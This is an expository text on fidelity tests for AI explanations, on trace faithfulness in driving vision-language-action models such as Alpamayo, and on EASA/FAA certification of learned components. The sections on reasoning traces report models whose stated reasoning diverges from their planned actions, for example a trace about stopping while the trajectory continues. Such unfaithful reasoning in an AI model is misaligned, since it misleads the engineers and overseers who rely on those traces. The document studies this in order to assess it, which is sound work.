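Anyone can get full access to some models, such as Alpamayo 1.5, whose weights NVIDIA (2026) released on 19 March 2026. Outside researchers can therefore probe or change its internal representation. A manufacturer may keep the weights of a production car's model secret but can still let an assessor submit edited frames and receive the outputs, which is enough to compute Shapley values and produce counterfactual explanations. An assessor who has only the records of past drives can use only a structural causal model and any traces the car stored.

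## Checking that an explanation is true to the model

A heat map for the missed pedestrian might highlight the hedge. Most people would find that convincing because hedges do hide people, but that is true whatever the network computed. An assessor who wants to rely on the map has to check its fidelity, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. None of the available tests proves fidelity, but each can reveal a particular way in which an explanation lacks it.

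### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the saliency maps of a trained image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using any network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the outlines, so the paper proposed two tests. In weight randomisation, the tester replaces the trained weights with random ones, from the last layer back to the first, and makes a new map after each step. In label randomisation, the tester shuffles the training labels, trains a second network until it has memorised them, and compares the two networks' maps. If a map hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned.

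Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients between a blank input and the real one, gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers had random weights, a viewer could still make out a bird in the map even though the correlation between the signed maps had dropped almost to zero, so looking at maps is a poor way to run this test.

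Later work made failures harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed this test too. A likely reason for the difference is that in a photograph of a single object, almost any map will fall on that object. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) came closer to the original result, reporting that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified produced different maps when the weights were randomized.

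A pass is also weak evidence. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that maps of pure noise score very well on the test, since two noise maps never resemble each other. It also found that randomising one layer of a common network, ResNet-34, left the network's output scores largely intact, because skip connections carry signals around the layer. A faithful map should then stay much the same, and the test would penalise it. Weight randomisation is useful for rejecting a method that ignores the network, but not for ranking the methods that remain. Because results vary with the model and the task, the assessor should run the test on the network being assessed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to object detectors, the type of network that would look for the pedestrian.

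The same idea applies to sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can produce features that score about as well for interpretability as those from trained networks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder itself at random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit the network's behaviour. An engineer who finds a feature that seems to represent pedestrians should check how many equally convincing features a random baseline produces.

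### Removing what the explanation ranks highest

If a map is right about which pixels matter, removing those pixels should change the output more than removing others. Suppose a network gives a clearly visible pedestrian a score of 0.9, and an engineer greys out the image a quarter at a time, starting with the pixels the map ranks highest. The score falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. When the engineer removes pixels in random order, it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The area under the curve is 0.30 for the map's order and 0.55 for the random order, and a lower area is better, so the map did better than chance. In the insertion test that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes, the tester instead starts from a baseline such as a blurred image and adds the top-ranked features first, and the score should rise quickly.

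A network has rarely seen a half-grey street in training, so its score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the greyed pixels mattered. To avoid this problem, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, retrained the network on images without the top-ranked pixels. Several common methods, including plain gradients, then did no better than a random ranking. However, retraining produces a different network from the one that will be on the road, which is the one the assessor wants to know about.

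Removal and randomisation tests can disagree about which explanation method is better. When Binder and colleagues replaced image regions with blurred copies, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed plain gradients, which do better under randomisation. Removal is the more relevant test for an investigator who wants to know which part of one image affected one output, but a good result supports only the explanation's ranking of image regions.

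### Comparing methods with each other

An assessor who runs several explanation methods on one frame will often get different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured this with scores such as the share of the top k features that two methods have in common, so two top-five lists that share two features score 0.4. They found that popular methods frequently disagreed, and that practitioners tended to resolve the disagreements by personal preference or rules of thumb.

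Two explanation methods can give different results that are both true to the network. Suppose the network's score for driving on is 0.1 in a clear frame and 0.9 in a frame with glare, a hedge, or both. Removing either factor alone from the frame with both leaves the score at 0.9, so this method gives each factor zero. Shapley values average each factor's effect over both orders of adding the factors, which gives each 0.4. An assessor who averaged the two results would get 0.2, which measures neither the effect of removing one factor nor the average effect of adding it.

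Two explanation methods can agree because they share a defect, so their agreement is not strong evidence that either is true to the model. Guided Grad-CAM, for example, is partly made from Guided Backpropagation, so the two should be expected to agree. Comparing methods is most useful as a warning that the conclusion of a safety argument depends on the choice of method. When it does, the developer should have to justify that choice before seeing the results.

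### Planting a known cause

The other tests have no correct answer to compare the explanation with. A tester can create one by training the model to rely on a known feature. For example, a developer could train a pedestrian detector on images in which a small sticker always appears with a pedestrian, confirm that the detector responds to the sticker, and then check whether the explanation identifies it.

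In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods on image classifiers using planted signals. The methods were ineffective when the user did not already know what to look for, especially when the signal was something like a blurred background. Some explanation maps also indicated reliance on a planted signal that the model did not use.

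In driving, the pilot by Priyadershi and colleagues was a test of this kind, because they had disturbed the clips themselves. SHAP often left the true disturbance out of its top five features. In one example, it ranked a change of brightness eighth, behind features describing the scenario and the shape of the trajectory. Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data in which they had planted known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of these features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data, so a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the right features.

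This is the most convincing of the four tests, but an explanation method that finds a planted sticker may still miss the effect of fog. Real causes may also be subtler than any a tester would think to plant.

### Whether traces and trajectories change together

A reasoning trace needs its own tests, because the model generates it along with the action. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at the action, and a trace can be functional without being faithful.

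The largest test of whether traces and trajectories change together is *Lost in Fog*, by Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026). Both work for NVIDIA, which developed the model they tested, Alpamayo-R1. They took 1,996 recorded driving clips and disturbed the images in eight ways: noise at four strengths, darkening, brightening, light fog and heavy fog. For each of the 15,968 pairs, they ran the model on the clean and the disturbed images with the same random seed. They counted a trace as changed if even one word differed. Few of these changes were trivial, since 98.9% of the changed traces had a different action word or referred to a different object.

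The trace changed in 5,443 pairs. In those, the trajectory deviated by 21.8 metres on average, against 4.1 metres where the trace stayed the same. By the formula given, the deviation is the square root of the summed squared distances at all 64 points of the trajectory, so 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical shift of about 2.7 metres at each point. The 5 metres that the paper treats as unsafe corresponds to only about 0.6 metres at each point, so its remark that 5 metres is enough to cross several lanes seems too strong.

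The rates they report imply roughly these counts:

| | Trajectory deviation above 5 m | Deviation of 5 m or less |
|---|---|---|
| Trace changed | 4,530 (28%) | 910 (6%) |
| Trace unchanged | 2,470 (15%) | 8,050 (50%) |

A changed trace was a fairly reliable sign of trouble, since 83% of changed traces came with a large deviation. But 35% of large deviations happened without any change in the text, so an unchanged trace was less reassuring. The signal's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random large deviation above a random small one, fell from 0.873 for the weakest noise to 0.681 for the strongest. The method also requires a clean copy of every frame, which a car driving in fog does not have.

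Priyadershi and Frtunikj also report a correlation of 0.99 between trace changes and trajectory deviation, but this is between averages for the eight disturbances. Across individual pairs, the correlation is 0.53. They accept that the link is correlational. Stronger noise would raise both averages even if text and trajectory had no influence on each other.

In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, a smaller study of the same model, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) blurred and partly covered the front camera's images. The trace and trajectory both changed in 83.4% of 265 cases, which they classify as faithful, and only the trajectory changed in 14.3%. The 83.4% is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the trace also changed in 88 of 100 clips when they altered only the random seed, so it would often change along with the trajectory by chance.

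Their comparison of stated and planned actions is more informative. In 37.9% of cases where the action stated in the trace was to stop, the planned trajectory continued. They also count 94 cases in which the trace omitted a nearby pedestrian, but their definition of "nearby" includes people up to 30 metres behind the car or 15 metres to the side, many of whom a good driver would not mention.

### Whether the trace drives the action

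To find out whether the text influences the trajectory, a tester has to change only the text. Under the strict standard given by Foutter and colleagues, if someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", a faithful model must turn right, and the image must have no other route through which it can restore the original action.

Manalu and colleagues made such edits in four driving models, reversing the stated decision, negating it, or replacing it with one from another scene. Any rewording can disturb a model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase and expressed the result as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras. They also deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. The table gives percentages calculated from their results, next to how often the model's action matched the trace before any edits. ORION's match rate comes from *VLADriveBench*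 (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and concerns speed, while the others concern left and right.

| Model | Action matches trace | Effect of changing the meaning | Effect of deletion or filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 74–100%, depending on scenario and distance | −1 to 4% | 7–8% |
| AutoVLA | 89–93% | 1–10% | 17–26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 49% | 2–15% | 1–7% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 46% | 14–19% | 0–3% |

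ORION and AutoVLA are the models whose actions best match their traces, but they are also the least affected by what the traces mean. Text and action can agree because both respond to the same image, so an assessor who checked only agreement would have picked out these two models as the faithful ones.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the meaning of a trace matters little in ORION. When they inserted a trace that had originally accompanied braking, the planned distance over three seconds fell by 0.437 metres on average. With the words in random order, it fell by 0.429 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" had almost twice the effect, 0.846 metres.

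The meaning of the trace affected how Alpamayo 1.5 drove. On an empty simulated road, a trace about a car ahead shortened the plan by 0.39 metres at two seconds, and after 5.9 seconds of driving the vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a claim that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, though it always stopped without the insertion. Even with the claim inserted, it stopped for a car blocking the lane. NVIDIA trained the model on real footage, so the simulator's images were unlike its training data, and Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit.

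The low match for the Alpamayo models may be partly due to how Manalu and colleagues measured direction. They used the point where the trajectory ended, and a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up on the right. Mayumu and colleagues, using different criteria, found that Alpamayo-R1's trajectories always included the nudges announced in its output. Until someone applies both measures to the same clips, the figures for stops are safer to rely on than those for steering.

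In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined braking in Alpamayo 1.5. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of the planned trajectories hit it. A probe could distinguish these scenes from otherwise identical ones without the obstacle almost perfectly, so the information was present in the network but had too little effect on the planned trajectory. Turning a stopped vehicle from lengthwise to broadside raised the share of reasoning traces containing an instruction to stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changes the image, so this result is only supporting evidence.

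The plan depended mostly on the car's recent speed. In a sample of unusual scenes, removing the speed history shifted the plan forwards or backwards about twelve times as much as blanking the cameras did, and swapping the trace had an even smaller effect. For braking, then, the 14–19% in the table is a fraction of an influence that is already small. The car at the crossing could therefore have generated a trace about stopping for the pedestrian and driven on, and an engineer who trusted the trace would have looked for a fault in the brakes.

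Developers are trying to train more faithful models. Foutter and colleagues compared 200 outputs from two training stages of an Alpamayo model and found that trajectories often improved when the reasoning did not. They then trained a critic to check that the scene description, justification, decision and trajectory were consistent, and used its scores as a reward. Measured faithfulness was 4% higher than with a method that rewards agreement between text and action, and 18% higher than with training on trajectory error alone. They note that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since a model can produce a consistent trace and compute its action in another way.

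*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its training traces from a rule-based planner, which records the constraints and safety checks that produced each trajectory. This makes the training examples faithful, which is an improvement on explanations that people or models write afterwards, but the trained model would still have to pass tests like those above.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

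Rudin (2019) argues that any explanation simpler than a black-box model must differ from it somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Rudin therefore prefers interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and warns against assuming that they will be less accurate.

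The logical point is sound for explanations that stand in for the whole model, but weaker against narrow claims. The claim "Without the glare, the network brakes for this frame" is incomplete but not approximate, because the engineer ran the network and saw the result. The tests above suggest that assessors should prefer such claims to general accounts of what a network responds to.

Her evidence on accuracy is strongest where each input is meaningful on its own. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as well as a proprietary scoring system used in US courts. A camera supplies only pixel values, and no one has written a short list of rules that reliably finds pedestrians from those.

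Partly interpretable designs are a compromise. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to predict concepts that people had labelled, such as wing colour, and then identify the bird from those concepts alone. A user can correct a wrong concept and see the answer change. The best version misidentified about 20% of birds, against 17.5% for an ordinary network, but the concept model was slightly more accurate at grading arthritis from knee X-rays. Later researchers found that the concept scores in such networks can contain extra information. A wing-colour score of 0.83 may encode more than wing colour, so the concepts need fidelity tests as well.

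The evidence on whether explainability methods worsen driving performance is limited and mixed. In Motzkus and Bernhard's work, adding a sparse autoencoder to a driving model slightly lowered its overall score. Traces seem to help. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo-R1's average trajectory error was 11.8% lower when it generated one. Some of that gain may come from the extra computation, since they suppressed the trace by limiting the model to a single word fragment. Foutter and colleagues report competitive driving performance after training for faithfulness. None of these systems is interpretable in Rudin's sense, and no one appears to have built a camera-based driving model that is interpretable in that sense and performs comparably. Her recommendation is easier to follow in the parts of a vehicle that work with speeds, distances and object lists.

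### What explanations do to the people who read them

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can mislead, so an interpretable model does not by itself protect its users against error. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. Participants who could see exactly how the model worked were better than the others at predicting its output when it used only two features, but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because the detail overloaded them.

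Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues found that even data scientists often trusted the output of explanation tools too much and misread it.

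Heat maps seem to be of limited help in finding defective models. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked participants to decide whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for sale. The participants relied mainly on whether the predicted breeds were right and made little use of the maps.

Explanations work better when they make the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with AI suggestions, and explanations reduced blind acceptance when the suggestions would otherwise have been laborious to check. Most of these participants were members of the public doing short tasks, and certifiers with months to spend may behave differently. But the finding supports using explanations that an assessor can verify independently. An assessor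 can check an edited frame by running it through the network again, but can check a fluent trace only against the trajectory.

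## Certifying a learned component for aircraft

Suppose a company has trained a network that finds the runway in camera images and shows the pilot whether the aircraft is on the correct approach path. Before airlines can use it, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States has to accept evidence that it is safe enough. Neither agency expects the company to explain every weight in the network. EASA began by writing general guidance for all applicants, whereas the FAA agrees on the evidence case by case and plans to generalise later.

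### Choosing the design assurance level

The company first has to work out the worst that could happen if the network failed. This sets the design assurance level, which determines how rigorous development and verification must be. The usual scale is A for failures with catastrophic effects, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none (Green Hills Software, 2025). DO-178C has 71 objectives for software at level A and 26 at level D.

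If pilots relied on the display in fog, a wrong runway position could cause a crash, and the network would need level A or B. EASA does not yet accept learned components at those levels. If the company restricts the aid to clear weather, when the pilot can compare the display with the view outside, a failure may count as major or minor, which means level C or D. The intended use can therefore determine whether the company can apply for certification.

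Bezzecchi and colleagues report that both authorities refuse to lower a learned component's assurance level, even if the applicant argues that the network is only a small part of a larger system.

EASA also numbers each application by how much authority it has. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system can act under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention. The runway aid is Level 1. The number is independent of the letter, so a system that only advises can still need level A if bad advice could cause a crash.

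### Learning assurance

EASA calls the extra work learning assurance. It covers all the planned steps that give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on inputs it has never seen. In a 2021 paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA described this as "opening the 'AI black box' as much as practicable". That description overstates what the method does, because most of the work concerns the data and the model's performance, not its internal logic.

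Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from system requirements to code, and up the right side by testing each stage against its requirements. EASA adds another V for data and training, which makes a W. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, outlined a similar process from an early draft of an industry standard. For the runway aid, it would go like this:

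1. The company defines the operational design domain, here the runways, weather, light and approach angles in which the aid must work. It then collects images that cover this domain and trains the network.
2. It tests the trained network for generalisation (new images from within the domain), stability (small disturbances to familiar images) and robustness (images near the domain's edge).
3. It converts the network into software for the aircraft's computer, using conventional methods.
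4. It tests the converted network on that computer, to confirm that it still behaves like the trained one.

The last step matters because the aircraft's computer may store weights with fewer digits, and small rounding errors can add up and change the estimated runway position. Conventional tests of the code would not reveal this, since the code may still meet its own requirements.

EASA's guidance for applicants, the Concept Paper, divides the work into numbered objectives. The table below lists those that Bezzecchi and colleagues single out, and its right-hand column adds examples for the runway aid.

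| Objective | What the applicant must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Set quality requirements for the data and verify that the data meet them | Check that the images include wet runways and that the runway edges carry correct labels |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and test the model on independent data | Measure the position error at airports absent from the training data |
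| LM-03 | Identify the training hardware and software, and qualify them if the safety argument relies on them | List the exact version of each training program |
| LM-04 | Give numerical bounds on how well the model generalises | Calculate an upper limit for the error rate on new approaches |
| LM-06 | Show that conversion for the aircraft does not degrade the model | Compare outputs before and after conversion |

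LM-04 sounds the most theoretical, but a basic version is simple. Suppose the network gives a wrong position in 1% of 10,000 test images, none of which the company used in training. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says with 99% confidence that the true error rate is below

0.01 + √(ln 100 / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5%. The calculation treats the network as a black box. Its weak point is the assumption that the test images are independent random samples of what the aircraft will meet. Ten thousand frames from 20 landings are far from independent, and no formula can correct for a type of runway that nobody photographed.

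A company could meet every objective in the table without knowing why the network produces any particular output. The traceability EASA asks for also differs from that in conventional software. The company must document how it produced each version of the model, from the raw data through the training runs to the final weights. An engineer can use this record to find which images went into a faulty version, but not which of them caused the fault.

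### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA separately requires explainability, which it defines as the "capability to provide the human with understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". Reliability is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because it implies that an applicant who submits heat maps should also submit tests of their fidelity.

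EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience. Development explainability is meant to help engineers and certifiers trace and justify the model's behaviour, while operational explainability is meant to help pilots and other users interpret an output and decide what to do. Issue 2 of the Concept Paper covers the first in its chapter on AI assurance and the second in its chapter on human factors.

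An engineer working on the runway aid might want to know whether the network relies on painted markings, because a network that does could fail when snow covers the runway. The pilot would probably find a warning that the view is outside the approved conditions more useful than a heat map. EASA expects operational explanations especially at Levels 1 and 2, where a person depends on the output.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several ways to meet the requirement. The applicant can choose a more interpretable architecture, apply techniques such as heat maps or rule extraction, and document in the safety analysis how outputs relate to inputs. If the model's internal logic still can't be fully understood, EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. For the runway aid, a conventional program could compare the network's position with satellite navigation and blank the display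 when they disagree. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi developer Joby Aviation described the same approach at an industry panel. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that he wants layers around each model that detect a fault, alert the pilot and return to a safe mode.

EASA thus treats opacity as a risk that an applicant can compensate for, not as a reason for refusal. But nobody has set a threshold for how much explanation is enough. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". That is sensible, but it leaves the applicant and its certifier to negotiate the level. The applicant would do well to get a written agreement on who needs which explanation before it chooses an architecture, because some architectures cannot supply the explanations required.

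### The European rules in December 2026

None of this guidance is binding yet, so for now EASA applies it to individual projects through special conditions and Certification Review Items, which set out what the applicant must show. Formal rules are on the way, partly because the EU's AI Act requires EASA to bring the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation law.

| Document | Content | Status |
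|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024 |
| NPA 2025-07, the first rulemaking proposal | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
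| Second rulemaking proposal | Applies the general specifications to each area of aviation | Planned for 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard | Process for developing and verifying learned components | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on its first proposal or issued the second. Neither the second proposal nor a final Issue 3 seems to have appeared by early December.

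ED-324/ARP6983 matters to applicants because it could become the accepted way to satisfy both authorities, as DO-178C is for conventional software. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing it through a joint committee. In August 2025 the committee's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave a target date of June 2026, with about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot still to resolve. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the end of December, and lists guidance on use cases for June 2027. Another delay would not be surprising, since the standard is still a draft and the committee is due to meet on 7 December.

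The first edition will cover only models at level C or below that learn from labelled examples before entering service, and it leaves out human factors. So the company with the runway aid could use it for much of its learning assurance, but would need another way to show that pilots can understand the display.

EASA's first approvals also appear to be late. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected them by the end of the year, but none appears to have been publicly announced by early December 2026. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, wrote that runway-overrun warning systems would probably come first, followed by traffic detection.

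### The FAA's case-by-case route

In the United States, the company would start from the existing rules and propose new evidence only where those rules clearly don't fit. It would agree on that evidence with the FAA in an issue paper, a document that records a certification problem and the agreed way to resolve it. The FAA's 2024 roadmap recommends starting with functions of low criticality, and treats experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as opportunities to gain experience.

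One of the roadmap's principles is to avoid treating AI as a person. Responsibility stays with the designers, who must show that the system's decisions trace back to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. The "or" seems to allow oversight in place of understanding when a model is opaque.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to turn them into requirements for their own system and to show that the deployed model meets them. The table gives invented examples for a network that recommends a cruising altitude.

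| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | The network gives the expected altitude in 99% of cases |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain | It gives no advice if the entered weight is out of range |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | On new flights, the average error is below 300 feet |
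| Level of confidence | Statistical measure of how good a calculated output is | The advice is within 2,000 feet of the best altitude, with 95% confidence |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when an input changes slightly | A 1% change in weight moves the advice by no more than 2,000 feet |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | The data include every permitted combination of weight and temperature range |

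An assessor can check all six by running the model and inspecting the data. Sensitivity comes closest to an explanation, since gradient saliency is based on the same quantity. But the FAA asks for a number that the applicant can compare with a limit without having to interpret it.

A model can satisfy most of these requirements and still have a dangerous flaw, because averages and percentages can hide rare failures. If the network performed badly only at one hot, high airport, its expected error might hardly change. The requirement for behaviour is supposed to exclude such cases, but it is the hardest to verify.

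### The cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace took a real network through this process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude for the aircraft. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. Kyle Ford of Collins said the function was not a new capability and the aim was to test the certification path.

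Collins and the FAA classified the function as level D because it only makes recommendations and a pilot always decides. A poor recommendation would usually waste fuel, and a crew normally needs clearance from air traffic control to change altitude. The low level also made it easier to agree on the evidence. Cofer, who works for Collins, explained in 2023 that level D treats software as a black box. Testing must show that the software meets its requirements, but the applicant must provide very little information about the implementation and none about unintended functions. For a neural network, Cofer suggested adding the operational design domain, the training and verification data, and a basic description of the architecture, for example that it has three layers.

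The white paper that Collins submitted was close to this. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it covered:

- the network's design, intended use and operational design domain
- the data, how Collins had collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. Ford said that Collins worked directly with the FAA for more than a year. Approval of the issue paper does not mean that the network is in airline service.

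Explanation seems to have played almost no part. The white paper's listed contents include nothing on why the network recommends one altitude over another, and at level D the FAA had little reason to ask for an explanation. Ford thinks pilots don't care whether a function uses a neural network or conventional software, as long as it works and alerts them when it fails.

The case is less useful as a precedent for the runway aid. Collins had a conventional algorithm for the same task, so it could presumably calculate the right answer for any combination of inputs and compare the network's answer with it. No algorithm can do this for every possible image of a runway, so people have to label the images, and they can label only those that someone has collected. The public account also comes mostly from Collins, since Cofer co-wrote the paper with Bezzecchi and colleagues. The account omits error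 rates and what the FAA questioned or rejected, which another applicant would most want to know.

### Judging the process or the finished model

The FAA is concerned that the draft ED-324/ARP6983 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the model that will fly. Conventional standards also rely heavily on process, but each stage of a conventional process produces something a reviewer can read, such as a requirement, a design or a piece of code. Training produces weights, which a reviewer cannot read in the same way. If a company trains two networks on the same data from different random starting values, the process evidence for both will be the same even if only one misjudges snow-covered runways, so only tests of the finished networks can tell them apart.

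The committee argued at an FAA meeting in August 2025 that the draft is based on objectives and performance. It said that applicants must still assess hazards, and that the ban on higher levels and on learning in service limits the risk. It also wrote that a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. This is hard to apply to a component that everyone expects to make some errors, unless "correct" means that the errors stay within agreed limits. The limits then matter most, and they are close to what the FAA wants applicants to specify.

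The FAA also needs process evidence. If frames from the same landing end up in both the training and the test data, the network will score well on test images nearly identical to some in its training data. An assessor could not discover this overlap by examining the deployed model, and so needs the development records to judge whether the test results can be trusted. The FAA's concern seems justified as a matter of priority, in that results from the finished model should decide the case and process evidence should establish that those results are sound.

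EASA worries most that the standard will arrive too late to support its rulemaking. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that companies may have to certify twice if the authorities don't converge, and that the cost could rule out learned components altogether. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA said their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight-deck automation together (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

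### Why levels A and B remain closed

EASA initially accepts no learned component at level A or B, and the committee behind ED-324/ARP6983 has not agreed on guidance for those levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. Opacity contributes to the lack of techniques, but how much depends on the network.

Authorities commonly expect a catastrophic failure to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion failure-free hours. Developers of conventional software instead use traceability and structural coverage to argue that the code contains no unintended functions, but neither method works for a neural network. Applicants at level D do not have to make that argument, which is why opacity caused Collins so little trouble.

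Cofer argued that simple networks could qualify at levels up to A if they have a few well-defined numerical inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum. The developer would have to show that the network has no unintended behaviour, using formal verification, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Five inputs with 50 values each give 50⁵ = 312.5 million combinations, which a computer running the network 10,000 times a second can test in under nine hours. The developer would still have to show that nothing unexpected happens between the tested points, for example by limiting how fast the output can change.

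Such methods can find real faults without explaining them. Cofer and colleagues used a formal verification tool on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. The authorities still bar even simple networks from levels A and B, so the obstacle for simple networks is caution and lack of experience more than opacity.

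For the runway aid, opacity is a more serious obstacle. No one can test every image, and Cofer concluded that complex networks cannot yet meet the objectives for high criticality. If engineers could read the network as they read code, they could check whether it relies on the runway itself or on something that is often nearby. They would still lack a complete list of the ways a runway can look, so even a fully transparent network might not qualify. Both problems affect the applications where learned components are most useful. Cofer noted that neural networks are best at perception, which is also the hardest function to verify, while simple functions usually have conventional alternatives. In Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, EASA observed that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants towards AI that reasons from explicitly stated knowledge.

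Proposed Issue 3 may allow limited exceptions to the level B requirement. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the document, describes a rule that would lower the required level by one if a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. If the final version keeps this rule, a company whose runway aid needs level B could apply at level C, provided it can measure both how many accidents the aid prevents and how many it might cause.

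## Arguing the safety of a driverless vehicle

Road regulators have no equivalent of EASA's ban on learned components at levels A and B. Companies already let neural networks decide when to brake for pedestrians, even though a failure can kill someone. They increasingly justify this with a safety case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, define a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

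*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the car stops for pedestrians at crossings in daylight". Evidence establishes a fact, such as the results of 2,000 runs on a test track. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it must explain why a car that stops for dummies on a track will also stop for people on a street. An assessor who accepts every test result can still reject the case if this reasoning is weak.

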